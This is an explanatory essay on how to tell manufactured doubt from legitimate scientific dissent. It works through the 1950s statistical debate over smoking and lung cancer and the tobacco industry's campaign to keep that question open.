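# Manufactured doubt and reasonable dissent: how disputes over established causal findings are characterised

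## What an established causal finding is, and what it means to manufacture doubt

Manufactured doubt is doubt about a well-supported scientific finding that someone produces or spreads to delay action rather than improve understanding. Historians developed the idea mainly from the conduct of American cigarette companies after 1953, then applied it to opponents of climate science. It has since become a common accusation in disputes over diet, COVID-19, social media and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. The people accused usually answer that they disagree in good faith about a question that is still scientifically unsettled.

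Choosing between those two descriptions requires some understanding of how a science settles a question. Most of the disputed findings are causal findings, which are conclusions that one thing produces another or raises the risk of it, rather than merely occurring with it.

### From association to cause

Researchers compare people who have been exposed to a suspected poison with people who have not, because deliberately exposing people in a randomised trial would be unethical. In the opening weeks of London's 1854 cholera epidemic, the physician John Snow compared households by water supplier. There were 71 deaths per 10,000 houses among customers of the Southwark and Vauxhall Company, whose water was grossly polluted, and 5 per 10,000 among customers of the Lambeth Company, whose water was free of sewage. The relative risk, which is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the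 unexposed, was therefore about 14. The absolute difference was 66 deaths per 10,000 houses, or about 0.7 per 100.

In *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture that epidemiologists still cite, the British medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) retold Snow's case. He argued that the difference between the death rates measures how much harm there is, but that their ratio is the better guide to whether the water caused it. The ratio is better because it helps researchers judge whether a confounder could be responsible. A confounder is a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect, and so can create an association between them. Suppose that poorer families tended to buy from Southwark and Vauxhall, and that poverty raised cholera deaths in some other way, such as through crowding. The company's customers would then die of cholera more often even if its water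 were harmless. But a confounder that could produce a fourteenfold difference by itself would have to be very closely correlated with the water supply, so anyone who looked for it should be able to find it. If nobody can, Hill thought, researchers may dismiss the "armchair critic" who argues only that such a factor might exist. At a relative risk of two or less, the critic has a much better case, because diet, exercise or some other habit could plausibly explain the association.

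Hill proposed considering an association from nine "viewpoints" before calling it causal, the first of which was its strength. The others are consistency (different people find it in different places and by different methods), specificity (the exposure goes with a particular disease), temporality (the exposure comes before the disease), biological gradient (disease increases with exposure), plausibility (known biology could account for it), coherence (it does not seriously conflict with what is known of the disease), experiment (removing the exposure reduces the disease) and analogy (a similar exposure does similar harm).

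In judging consistency, Hill gave most weight to agreement between studies of different design, since one mistake is unlikely to run through all of them. He borrowed an example in which researchers ask patients with a perforated ulcer about recent domestic crises, and ask hernia patients the same questions for comparison. A man whose wife has just left him can put off treatment for a hernia but must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer. Crises will therefore turn up more often among the ulcer patients whether or not they cause ulcers, however many times the study is repeated.

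The case of the nickel refiners of South Wales comes close to an unplanned experiment. Among roughly a thousand workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, when about one death was expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancers of the nasal sinuses, when a fraction of one was expected. Deaths from other causes were about normal. The refinery had changed some of its processes in 1923, before anyone suspected a hazard, and no man who joined after that year had developed nasal cancer. When Hill spoke, nobody had identified the substance responsible and animal experiments had until recently given no clue, yet he had no difficulty calling the refinery a grave industrial hazard.

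None of Hill's nine viewpoints is indispensable, and he refused to turn them into rules. They help people judge whether any other explanation fits the facts as well as cause and effect does. Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, complain that later writers cite his lecture almost exclusively for the "Bradford Hill criteria", as though it had supplied the checklist that Hill warned against. In a dispute, this misreading lets an opponent challenge a causal finding by pointing to any criterion it doesn't meet.

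### Consensus and dissent

Panels appointed by governments and professional societies, rather than individual researchers, usually make this judgement for the public. They read all the studies together, and the better panels have their own work reviewed. Oreskes (2015), in *From nuclear winter to climate change*, describes an example from the early 1990s, when the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed second-hand smoke. Independent reviewers told the agency that its draft was too weak on children's respiratory illness, and they unanimously endorsed listing the smoke as a proven carcinogen.

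A panel's verdict also depends on the scale it uses to grade evidence. The Concussion in Sport Group does not recognise repeated blows to the head as a cause of chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a degenerative brain disease. *Applying the Bradford Hill Criteria for Causation to Repetitive Head Impacts* (2022) argues that the group used a scale designed for clinical decisions, which suits questions about treatments far better than those about environmental exposures. Two honest panels using different scales could read the same studies and disagree about whether the causal finding is "established".

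Scientific consensus is wide, but not necessarily unanimous, agreement among the researchers competent to judge a question. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), treats agreement as a sign of knowledge when the researchers mean the same things by their terms, draw on several kinds of evidence, and differ in politics, sex and employer. These conditions matter because interested parties can build a consensus as well as attack one. For example, De Melo-Martín, in *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them* (2023), describes how drug companies helped to form a medical consensus that understated the risk of addiction to prescription opioids.

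Dissent is objection to a widely held scientific conclusion, whatever its motive or merit. Some dissent is eventually accepted. The theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, for example, began as a marginal view. Even dissent that fails to replace the accepted theory can expose a weak point in it and lead scientists to fix it.

### Where the idea of manufactured doubt came from

The historian Robert Proctor coined the word "agnotology" for the study of ignorance. *Agnotology* (Proctor and Schiebinger, 2008) collects essays on how people come not to know things. In the opening chapter, Proctor distinguishes three kinds of ignorance: the kind from which all inquiry starts, the kind that follows from studying one thing and neglecting another, and the kind that somebody engineers. The second kind arose, for instance, when European traders carried quinine home but ignored the plants that women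 in the colonies used to end pregnancies, perhaps without anybody deciding to suppress that knowledge. Proctor argues that cigarette companies, by contrast, deliberately worked to keep the question of harm open for as long as they could. He concedes that the notion of engineered ignorance "easily lends itself to paranoia".

Michaels (2006), in *Manufactured Uncertainty*, described the same conduct as a service that consulting firms sold to companies. The firms offered "product defense", which meant finding fault with whatever research threatened a client's product. One of the clearest cases concerns phenylpropanolamine, a decongestant and appetite suppressant. Reports of strokes in young women who took it began in the early 1970s. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised official questions some twenty years later, the manufacturers agreed to pay for a study by an investigator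 they would choose, with a design that they and the agency would both approve. In October 1999 they learned that the study, done at Yale, had confirmed the link, and they hired consultants to attack it. The FDA estimated that the drug was causing 200 to 500 strokes a year among people aged 18 to 49.

A sponsor may honestly discover a flaw only after seeing the data, so the attack alone would prove little. The charge is more persuasive because the dispute lasted almost a year, and the companies had reformulated products ready to ship when the agency asked for the drug's withdrawal in November 2000. While overseeing safety in the US nuclear weapons complex, Michaels had tightened its limit on the toxic metal beryllium over the industry's objections, and Proctor had testified against cigarette makers. Their involvement in such disputes is no reason to reject what they found, but the vocabulary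 did come from people who had opposed industry.

*Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010), by two historians of science, brought the idea to a wide public. It traces challenges to a series of environmental findings. On ozone, for example, industry representatives and other sceptics doubted that the layer was thinning, called the loss trivial, or blamed volcanoes. The book follows a small group of eminent American physicists through these disputes. They had risen as Cold War advisers, and three of them founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to defend President Reagan's missile shield, later turning to climate. Oreskes and Conway named the shared method the "Tobacco Strategy", because cigarette companies had used it since 1953 to keep the link between smoking and disease looking unsettled.

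As Oreskes restates their explanation, these men and their allies were driven less by money than by fear that each new regulation would lead towards state control of private life, and they presented a political objection as a scientific one. On this account, a person can manufacture doubt without being paid and while sincerely believing in the cause it serves. Oreskes accepts that new data always justify reopening a debate, but objects to people who reopen one without any.

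Reviewers mostly accepted the documents in *Merchants of Doubt* but argued about how much they proved. In *Roundtable Review of Merchants of Doubt*, edited by Hamblin (2011), the historian Spencer Weart called the book "a prosecutor's case, and a convincing one", but he also pointed out where its evidence was weaker. Documents show that the physicist William Nierenberg helped soften the summary of a 1983 report on acid rain. The book could not prove deliberate distortion in a report on global warming from the same summer, and Nierenberg's son published a rejoinder with two co-authors.

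Hulme, in *My 2010 'Climate Book of the Year'* (2026), recalls a deeper objection from the sociologist Brian Wynne, that the book does not examine why doubt is such an effective political weapon. Wynne's answer was that governments and campaigners had relied on science to settle questions that science alone cannot decide. If a politician promises to base a policy entirely on the science, anyone who dislikes the policy has good reason to attack the science.

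### Enough evidence for what?

Doubt about a finding stops a policy only if the policy has to wait until the finding is settled, and often it doesn't have to. According to Michaels, US nuclear regulators had good reason by early 2002 to suspect damage at the Davis–Besse reactor in Ohio, because two similar reactors had cracked. Staff drafted an order to shut it down, but a manager first wanted absolute proof, which only a shutdown and inspection could provide. The order never went out. Inspectors later found that acid had eaten through six inches of steel, leaving a thin, bulging layer to hold in the coolant.

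The manager considered only one of the two possible mistakes. Philosophers call the general problem inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Suppose the evidence gives a 30 per cent chance that a chemical causes a disease. Manufacturers use it to colour sweets and to preserve a cheap medicine, and equal numbers of people consume each. In this example, only mistaken decisions do harm. If the chemical causes the disease, leaving it in either product will do 20 units of harm. If it doesn't, banning it will do 1 unit of harm for the sweets, which can be coloured another way, and 30 for the medicine, because some patients would go without it.

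| Product | Expected cost of a ban | Expected cost of no ban | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweets | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | Ban |
| Medicine | 0.7 × 30 = 21 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | No ban |

The chemical and the evidence are the same in both rows. A ban is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a missed hazard. This fraction is the evidential threshold, the amount of evidence required before acting, and is about 5 per cent for the sweets and 60 per cent for the medicine.

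Hill had reasoned the same way without the algebra. He thought slight evidence could justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, and fair evidence could justify changing an industrial oil. Making people give up cigarettes, or the fats and sugar they like, required very strong evidence, but he did not think this meant answering every critic before acting.

Philosophers disagree about whether scientists should weigh the consequences of error. Richard Rudner argued that they must, because no evidence fully verifies a hypothesis, and a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey (1956) quoted that argument but concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report a probability and leave the consequences to be weighed by whoever has to act. But Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, used studies of dioxin,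 a toxic pollutant, to argue that the consequences of error already bear on choices researchers make during a study. One such choice is the threshold for statistical significance. Many fields count a result as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. Miller points out that applying this convention to a suspected poison means presuming it safe and leaving the burden of proof with those who think otherwise.

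Disputes over harm often run together three questions: whether a finding is true, whether it is established, and whether the evidence is enough to act on. Whether it is true depends only on the world. A nineteenth-century prize essayist cited the idea that a ship's passenger might catch typhus from vermin as a model of absurd inference. Lice do carry typhus, so the idea was true well before it was established. Doctors once treated it as established that stress and acid caused ulcers, and that turned out to be wrong. Whether the evidence is enough to act on also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Action can be justified long before a finding is established, and can remain unjustified long afterwards if the remedy would do more harm than the problem. An opponent of regulation gains by answering "it isn't proven" when the question is whether to act. Campaigners can make the opposite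 mistake and call a finding established because they are sure that somebody ought to act.

### What the two descriptions do

Calling a dispute "legitimate disagreement" keeps the question open, which usually favours whoever is already selling the product. Proctor and Schiebinger's volume records that the medical historian Kenneth Ludmerer testified for the cigarette industry that there was "room for responsible disagreement" even after the Surgeon General's report of 1964, and that there always is. This is hard to fault as a remark about science in general. Hill also held that all scientific work is incomplete, but he added that this gives nobody the freedom to ignore existing knowledge or to postpone the action it seems to demand.

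Calling doubt "manufactured" shifts attention from the argument to the person making it, which is sometimes sensible. According to figures that Michaels reproduces, 94 of 104 government-funded animal studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, had reported an effect by December 2004, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies had. Readers who lack the training to check all 115 experiments can learn something from these figures, but not which experiments were sound. De Melo-Martín argues that bad motives do not prevent research from being good.

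The accusation also contains two claims that need separate proof. The first is that the finding was well supported when the doubter attacked it, and the evidence for this is in the studies. The second is that the doubter meant to delay action, and the evidence for this is in memos, contracts and budgets. Proving one claim does not prove the other, because someone can set out to delay action on a poorly supported finding, or question a well-supported one without being hired to.

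## Smoking and lung cancer: the scientific objections of the 1950s

In the 1950s some of the best statisticians in Britain and America doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. Cigarette companies had by then set up a research committee and were publicising such doubts. The objections deserve to be judged separately from that publicity, against the evidence scientists had at the time, because several were good.

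### From hospital patients to doctors

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, and others suspected car exhaust, tarred roads or tobacco. German researchers had compared the smoking histories of lung cancer patients and healthy people in 1939 and 1943, but English-speaking scientists rarely cited that work until much later, according to the 2020 review *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*.

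Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, reported a much larger case-control study, a design that compares the past of people who already have a disease with that of people who don't. Austin Bradford Hill later proposed the nine viewpoints, and Richard Doll was a physician working with him. Their interviewers questioned patients in twenty London hospitals. For each patient with lung cancer, they also questioned one without cancer, of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital. Each group contained 649 men and 60 women.

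| | Lung cancer patients | Patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Men who had never smoked regularly | 2 of 649 (0.3%) | 27 of 649 (4.2%) |
| Women who had never smoked regularly | 19 of 60 (31.7%) | 32 of 60 (53.3%) |
| Male smokers on 25 or more cigarettes a day | 26.0% | 13.5% |

A study like this can't measure risk directly, because the researchers decide how many sick and healthy people to include, but it can compare odds. Smokers outnumbered non-smokers by 647 to 2 among the men with lung cancer and by 622 to 27 among the other men, so the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the men with cancer. The American statistician Jerome Cornfield later proved that this odds ratio is close to the relative risk when a disease is rare, according to a page of material on him compiled by Milo Schield. The figure of 14 is very imprecise, though, because only two of the male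 cancer patients were non-smokers.

Doll and Hill estimated how many Londoners smoked each amount. They put the risk of lung cancer, relative to non-smokers, at 6 times for people who smoked about 3 cigarettes a day, 19 for 10 a day, 26 for 20, 49 for 35 and 65 for 60. They called these figures speculative, but the risk clearly rose with the amount smoked.

Doll and Hill also checked whether their interviewers had biased the result. The interviewers nearly always knew which patients had lung cancer and could have pressed them harder about smoking. But 209 patients the interviewers believed had lung cancer turned out not to have it. These patients had reported smoking about as much as the other patients without lung cancer, and much less than those who had it, so the interviewers' expectations can't explain the result. Doll and Hill could not think of any common cause that would lead someone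 both to take up smoking and to develop cancer decades later. They concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing the disease.

Sick people may still misremember how much they smoked. In 1951 Doll and Hill therefore began a cohort study, which records people's habits first and then tracks who falls ill. They wrote to British doctors, whose deaths would be easy to trace through the medical register. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) reports that two thirds of the men, 34,439 in all, sent usable replies. In the first four and a half years, 1,714 of the men aged 35 or over died, 84 of them from lung cancer. *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Burney, 1959), a statement by the US Surgeon General, gives the death rates, from which the relative risks can be calculated.

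| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 |
| Light | 47 | 7 |
| Moderate | 86 | 12 |
| Heavy (more than 25 cigarettes a day) | 166 | 24 |

Heavy smoking was associated with about 1.6 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 men each year. Critics sometimes objected that most smokers never get lung cancer, which is true and compatible with a relative risk of 24.

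E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn also found the association in an American cohort of 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69, whom they followed for 44 months. Lung cancer killed 127.2 per 100,000 a year among those who had smoked only cigarettes and 12.8 among those who had never smoked, a relative risk of about 10.

### Fisher and Berkson

Ronald Fisher, who had done more than anyone to work out how scientists should design experiments, argued in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958) that when two things go together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both. An experimenter can rule out the last two by assigning the supposed cause at random. But nobody could order a thousand teenagers to smoke thirty cigarettes a day and forbid another thousand to smoke at all. Without such an experiment, Fisher thought, more surveys of the same kind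 added little. He had read that nineteen investigations agreed with Doll and Hill, and he dismissed them as "mere repetitions". This was a serious point, and Hill himself made it seven years later with the ulcer and hernia patients.

Fisher suspected that the common cause was genetic. Inbred strains of mice differ in the cancers they get, and he thought people probably differed too. He also thought that genes influenced whether a person smoked cigarettes, a pipe or neither, and cited a study of identical and fraternal twins in support. Genes that made people both more likely to smoke cigarettes and more vulnerable to lung cancer would confound the association between the two. Fisher did not claim to have proved this, and he asked researchers to find out whether smokers and non-smokers differed genetically.

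The findings on inhaling troubled Fisher most. Among smokers in Doll and Hill's 1950 study, 61.6 per cent of the lung cancer patients reported that they inhaled, against 67.2 per cent of the patients without cancer. If smoke causes lung cancer, inhaling it should increase the risk. Fisher noticed that the result was odder still, because heavy smokers in Britain inhaled more often than light smokers and also got more lung cancer. Inhalers should therefore have been more common among the cancer patients even if inhaling itself had no effect. He complained, fairly, that Doll and Hill had then failed to ask 40,000 doctors whether they inhaled.

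But Fisher made the anomaly look bigger than it was. He didn't mention that Doll and Hill had also compared the lung cancer patients with all the other patients they interviewed, allowing for age and sex, and found practically no difference. He also wrote that Doll and Hill had blamed the result on patients who misunderstood the question. They had raised that possibility, but reported that their interviewers didn't believe it, and accepted the finding. The absence of the expected association between inhaling and lung cancer is still a puzzle, though a smaller one than an apparent protective effect would be.

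Fisher also suggested that early cancer causes smoking. He reasoned that a precancerous lung may be slightly inflamed for years, and that the vague discomfort may lead people to smoke. He considered this less likely than a genetic cause, but did not think anyone had excluded it.

Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, worried that the cohort studies' methods might be flawed, because they found that smokers died more often from a wide variety of diseases that nobody thought had the same cause.

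Burney quotes three explanations that Berkson offered. The associations might be spurious, because the people in the studies were not a proper sample and death certificates contain errors. Non-smokers might be "biologically self-protective" people who resist all kinds of disease. Or smoking might speed up ageing, so that smokers died at the rate of older non-smokers, in which case cigarettes would still kill people early.

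Berkson's worry about sampling was reasonable, since a third of British doctors had not sent a usable reply to the questionnaire. If ill people tended to ignore it, and ill non-smokers did so more often than ill smokers, the smokers in the study would have been sicker than the non-smokers from the start. They would then have died at a higher rate even if smoking were harmless.

### How common would a hidden cause have to be?

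In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues answered the critics one by one. In their best-known argument, they supposed that smoking had no effect and that some hidden factor produced the whole association, then calculated how common that factor would have to be.

Let *s* be the share of smokers who carry the factor and *n* the share of non-smokers who do. Let *a* be the risk of lung cancer for a person with the factor and *b* the lower risk for a person without it. Because smoking has no effect, *a* and *b* are the same for smokers and non-smokers. The average risk in each group is then:

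- smokers: *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*
- non-smokers: *n* × *a* + (1 − *n*) × *b*

If the observed relative risk is *r*, the smokers' risk is *r* times the non-smokers' risk:

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b* = *r* × [*n* × *a* + (1 − *n*) × *b*]

Moving everything with *a* to the left and everything with *b* to the right gives:

*a* × (*s* − *r* × *n*) = *b* × [*r* × (1 − *n*) − (1 − *s*)]

Smokers must carry the hidden factor more often than non-smokers, or it could not raise their risk above that of non-smokers. So 1 − *s* is smaller than 1 − *n*, and multiplying 1 − *n* by *r* only makes it larger. The right-hand side therefore can't be negative, and neither can the left. Since *a* is positive, *s* must be at least *r* × *n*, which means the hidden factor must be at least *r* times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

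A factor that is exactly *r* times as common among smokers as among non-smokers can explain the whole association only if nobody without the factor ever develops lung cancer. If some people without it do, the difference in risk between smokers and non-smokers shrinks, so the factor must be more than *r* times as common among smokers. The table uses *r* = 9, roughly the figure Cornfield and colleagues used, and compares this extreme case with a factor that multiplies the risk by 20.

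| Non-smokers with the factor | Smokers who must have it, if only carriers get lung cancer | Smokers who must have it, if it multiplies the risk by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 51% |
| 5% | 45% | 87% |
| 10% | 90% | Impossible (more than 100%) |

No factor carried by more than a ninth of non-smokers could by itself explain smokers' higher rate of lung cancer. For the heaviest smokers, whose relative risk was about 60, the limit falls to one non-smoker in sixty. The factor would also have to become more common at every step from light to heavy smoking, because the death rate rises at every step.

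By a similar argument, the factor must also multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least *r*, but a factor that only just meets both minimums can't explain the whole association. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) uses the relative risk of 10.73 from Hammond and Horn's study as an example. A factor that was 10.73 times as common among smokers and also multiplied the risk by 10.73 could by itself create an association of at most 10.73 × 10.73 ÷ (10.73 + 10.73 − 1), or about 5.6. Smoking would still have to nearly double the risk to account for the rest.

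None of this proves that the factor doesn't exist. In a commentary that Schield reproduces, the epidemiologist J. P. Vandenbroucke stresses that the argument only makes candidates hard to find. Its strength also depends on how thoroughly people have searched for them. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) recounts that Cornfield and colleagues had considered age, sex, marital status, diagnostic practice, city living and exposure to pollutants. To complete the objection that the cause might be genetic, a critic now had to suggest a gene, or some other factor, that was at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

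Geneticists eventually found a common cause of the kind Fisher had imagined. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) describes variants on chromosome 15 that affect smoking behaviour and directly affect lung cancer. However, such genes could explain away the association between smoking and lung cancer only if they satisfied Cornfield's condition, and the same paper still treats the association as causal.

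### How the other objections fared

Berkson's sampling objection could be tested. If the smokers had simply been sicker when they joined the study, many of the sickest would have died early and the gap between smokers and non-smokers would have shrunk. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, singles out the reply to this objection as especially clear. The association with lung cancer was stronger in the later part of the study than in the earlier part, a pattern that the smokers' earlier illness could hardly have produced.

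The evidence also counted against the idea that non-smokers were simply more robust people. General robustness should protect people from most diseases to a broadly similar degree. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll and Peto, 1976) examined 20 years of deaths among the British doctors and found that cigarette smokers under 70 died at about twice the rate of lifelong non-smokers. The early cohorts had found ratios of 10 or more for lung cancer. A trait that explained both figures would have to protect the lungs far more than the rest of the body.

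Berkson was nevertheless right that smoking was associated with many diseases. Doll and Hill believed in 1950 that the association was specific to lung cancer, but later evidence showed that smokers also die more often of many other diseases. After following the doctors for 50 years, Doll and colleagues attributed less than half of the smokers' excess deaths to lung cancer, and they judged most of the other associations to be largely causal too. Cigarette smoke contains many substances and reaches many organs through the blood, so there was never a strong reason to expect it to cause only one disease. But some of the associations were partly confounded, consistent with Berkson's suspicion. Smokers drank more, which raised their deaths from cirrhosis, and their extra deaths from accidents and violence probably reflected drinking and risk-taking, although two of the doctors died in fires after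 smoking in bed. These external causes made up less than 3 per cent of the excess deaths.

The strongest evidence against the genetic explanation came from people who gave up smoking. Burney gives death rates for the best-confirmed lung cancers in Hammond and Horn's study. Among men who smoked a pack or more a day, the rate was 157.1 per 100,000, but among men who had smoked that much and stopped at least ten years earlier, it was 60.5. The corresponding rates for lighter smokers were 57.6 and 8.3, and the rate for men who had never smoked was 3.4. Stopping doesn't change anyone's genes, but Fisher could have replied that people who manage to stop are genetically different from people who don't, which is possible. Genes would then have to influence whether men smoked heavily, smoked lightly, quit or never smoked, and also produce the observed cancer risk in each group. They would still not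 explain the increase in lung cancer, because a population's genes barely change in 25 years.

Fisher thought the increase in lung cancer came partly from better diagnosis and partly from the growth of cities, where the disease was more common. Doll and Hill had already cited evidence that the recorded rate was rising as fast in rural districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities. Burney accepted that polluted air probably contributed, but smokers had more lung cancer than non-smokers in both town and country. Fisher also pointed out that smoking had spread faster among women, while lung cancer was rising faster among men. Doll and Hill had addressed this in 1950. Most women old enough to get the disease had never smoked or had only recently begun, and the disease takes decades to appear.

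The weakest objection was that early cancer makes people smoke. Fisher imagined a precancerous period of about fifteen years, but the patients had typically started smoking 20 to 50 years before they fell ill. The doctors' study later showed that serious illness often makes people stop smoking. This hides some of the harm from smoking because those who continue look healthier than they otherwise would.

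Two difficulties remained unresolved in 1959. One was inhaling, for which Doll and Hill could only suggest that the size of the smoke particles might matter. The other was that animals that breathed smoke had not developed the common human kind of lung cancer, although researchers had produced skin cancers in animals by painting them with cigarette tar. Burney called the inhalation experiments inconclusive. A scientist could reasonably want both problems solved, but neither provided another explanation for the cohort results, and people had accepted Snow's conclusion about cholera and dirty water before anybody knew what the water contained.

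### Fisher's consultancy

During the controversy, Fisher was a paid consultant to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee, which British cigarette companies had founded. He did not mention this role in his 1958 essay.

Fisher's argument that an association can have a common cause was sound whoever paid for it, and Cornfield and colleagues were right to answer it with algebra and evidence. The payment matters more where readers had to trust Fisher. They had to take his word that leading statisticians were "exceedingly skeptical" and that Hill had privately declined to claim proof. They were also likely to rely on his summary of the research, which was slanted. He left out the second comparison on inhaling. He also wrote that Doll and Hill had started with a simple claim about all tobacco and withdrawn it when pipes turned out to be less dangerous, but their first paper already reports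 that pipe smoking carried a smaller risk.

Anyone can find these errors by comparing the two papers, and they would still be errors if Fisher had received no money from the tobacco industry. The errors don't show that he was insincere, since people often misreport their opponents without being paid to. Knowing about the money would have given readers a good reason to look up the original.

### When was the dispute closed?

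Official bodies reached their conclusions over several years. In 1957 a study group formed by two American health charities and two government institutes judged the evidence "beyond reasonable doubt", and Britain's Medical Research Council called the relationship one of direct cause and effect. In 1959 Burney named smoking as the principal cause of the increase in lung cancer. Much more evidence had accumulated by the time the Public Health Service (1964) reviewed the subject again for that reason, and the Surgeon General's report concluded that cigarette smoking was causally related to lung cancer in men. The evidence on women was more limited, and Doll and Hill's first study had included only 60 women with the disease.

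Not everyone who held out during these years was foolish or paid to object. *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the report on smoking that Britain's Royal College of Physicians published in 1962, describes how the pathologist Ernest Kennaway had pointed to cigarettes in 1947. His work had little influence because many people did not yet regard statistical correlation as a legitimate way to explain a disease. On this account, the early argument was partly about what should count as proof. Zwahlen, an epidemiologist writing fifty years later, concedes that Cornfield and colleagues could not truly refute every counter-argument. They won by showing that smoking explained the whole body of evidence much better than any rival explanation did.

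Fisher and Cornfield also disagreed about how much evidence was needed to justify public action. Fisher thought it rational for a man to give up cigarettes as insurance against a danger he couldn't measure, but he objected to a publicly funded campaign that might frighten a hundred million smokers "without knowing for certain" that they had anything to fear. He described the harm of a false alarm in detail and gave almost no weight to the deaths that would follow from failing to warn of a real danger. Cornfield and colleagues agreed that more research was needed, but thought the evidence was already sufficient for public health measures. Even if the probability of harm was much lower than they estimated, the number of lives at risk made a warning worthwhile.

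The objections therefore stopped being reasonable at different times. In 1950 it was reasonable to doubt almost everything about the association, although it warranted investigation. By 1958 the cohort studies had ruled out faulty memory and biased interviewers as explanations, but Fisher's common cause and Berkson's sampling problem still deserved an answer, which came in 1959. After that, a critic who merely mentioned an unknown gene was not engaging with the argument, and by 1964 critics had had five years to propose a factor that met Cornfield's condition. Schield notes that Fisher, who died in 1962, never replied.

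Published dissent continued after the 1964 verdict, although *The Smoke-Filled Debate*, a summary of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account, credits that verdict with ending the argument for good. Sterling (1975) was still questioning the causal case in *A critical reassessment of the evidence bearing on smoking*, published in the *American Journal of Public Health*. A journal may have good reasons to print such a paper, since old studies can contain unnoticed mistakes. But by 1975 a critic had to offer a rival explanation that fitted the death rates of heavy smokers, light smokers and people who had stopped, rather than just point out that nobody had randomly assigned people to smoke.

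## The tobacco industry's campaign to keep the question open

Statisticians argued about smoking and lung cancer for about ten years, but the cigarette companies publicly disputed the link for about fifty, according to the American judge who later examined their conduct. Their campaign began more than four years before Fisher's 1958 essay, so his objections didn't prompt it, though the companies soon publicised doubts like his.

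### From the Plaza Hotel to the Frank Statement

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the most widely circulated publication in the world, ran an article titled "Cancer by the Carton". Six months later, doctors at Memorial Sloan-Kettering in New York finished a study in which mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancers, and national newspapers covered the results. The industry panicked, according to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018).

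On 14 December 1953 the heads of nearly all the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, though Liggett stayed away. Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* reports that they agreed the evidence reaching the popular press had put them in a crisis, and decided to respond with public relations, which had worked for them before. They hired the firm Hill and Knowlton. SourceWatch's *The Frank Statement original draft* recounts that John Hill coached them on the advertisement that followed.

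"A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" filled a page in more than 400 newspapers on 4 January 1954 and reached an estimated 43 million Americans. Fourteen companies and trade associations sponsored the statement, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *TIRC Announced* preserves its text. The sponsors wrote that research indicated many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They added that the statistics cited against smoking could apply "with equal force" to many other aspects of modern life.

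Some of this was defensible in January 1954, because results from the cohort studies had not yet appeared and scientists did disagree. The remark about statistics was much weaker. It could be true only if some other habit was about as strongly associated with lung cancer as smoking was, and the companies named none. Expert opinion was also moving against them. A chronology in the UCSF Industry Documents Library records that in February 1954 Britain's Minister of Health told the House of Commons that the government's cancer advisers had considered Doll and Hill's report and reached the same conclusions.

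Elsewhere in the advertisement, the companies wrote about themselves. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", and that they put people's health above every other consideration in their business. They promised to pay for research under a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity", with advice from scientists who had no stake in the industry. No study of lung cancer could show whether they meant any of this, because that depended on what they privately believed and what they went on to do.

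### The research committee

The companies set up the body they had promised, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, and the prominent geneticist C. C. Little ran it from 1954. Its stated purpose was to support research on tobacco and health. Weatherall and colleagues, following Oreskes and Conway, say that in practice it mainly looked for, funded and promoted research that contradicted the case against smoking. In its first year it sent almost 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet called "A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy", which emphasised favourable research and questioned the rest. The companies renamed the committee the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, after the Surgeon General's report, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*.

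Much of the research that the committee supported was sound. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, for example, showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The companies valued the finding because it gave them another cause to talk about. This tactic is industrial distraction, which means funding or publicising accurate research on other causes of a harm to draw attention away from the industry's own product. Hueper's results were credible regardless of who paid for them, but they gave no reason to think cigarettes were safe, since a disease can have more than one cause.

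### "Doubt is our product"

The campaign's best-known sentence comes from a nine-page 1969 paper, "Smoking and Health Proposal". The paper states that "Doubt is our product" because doubt is the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and to establish a controversy.

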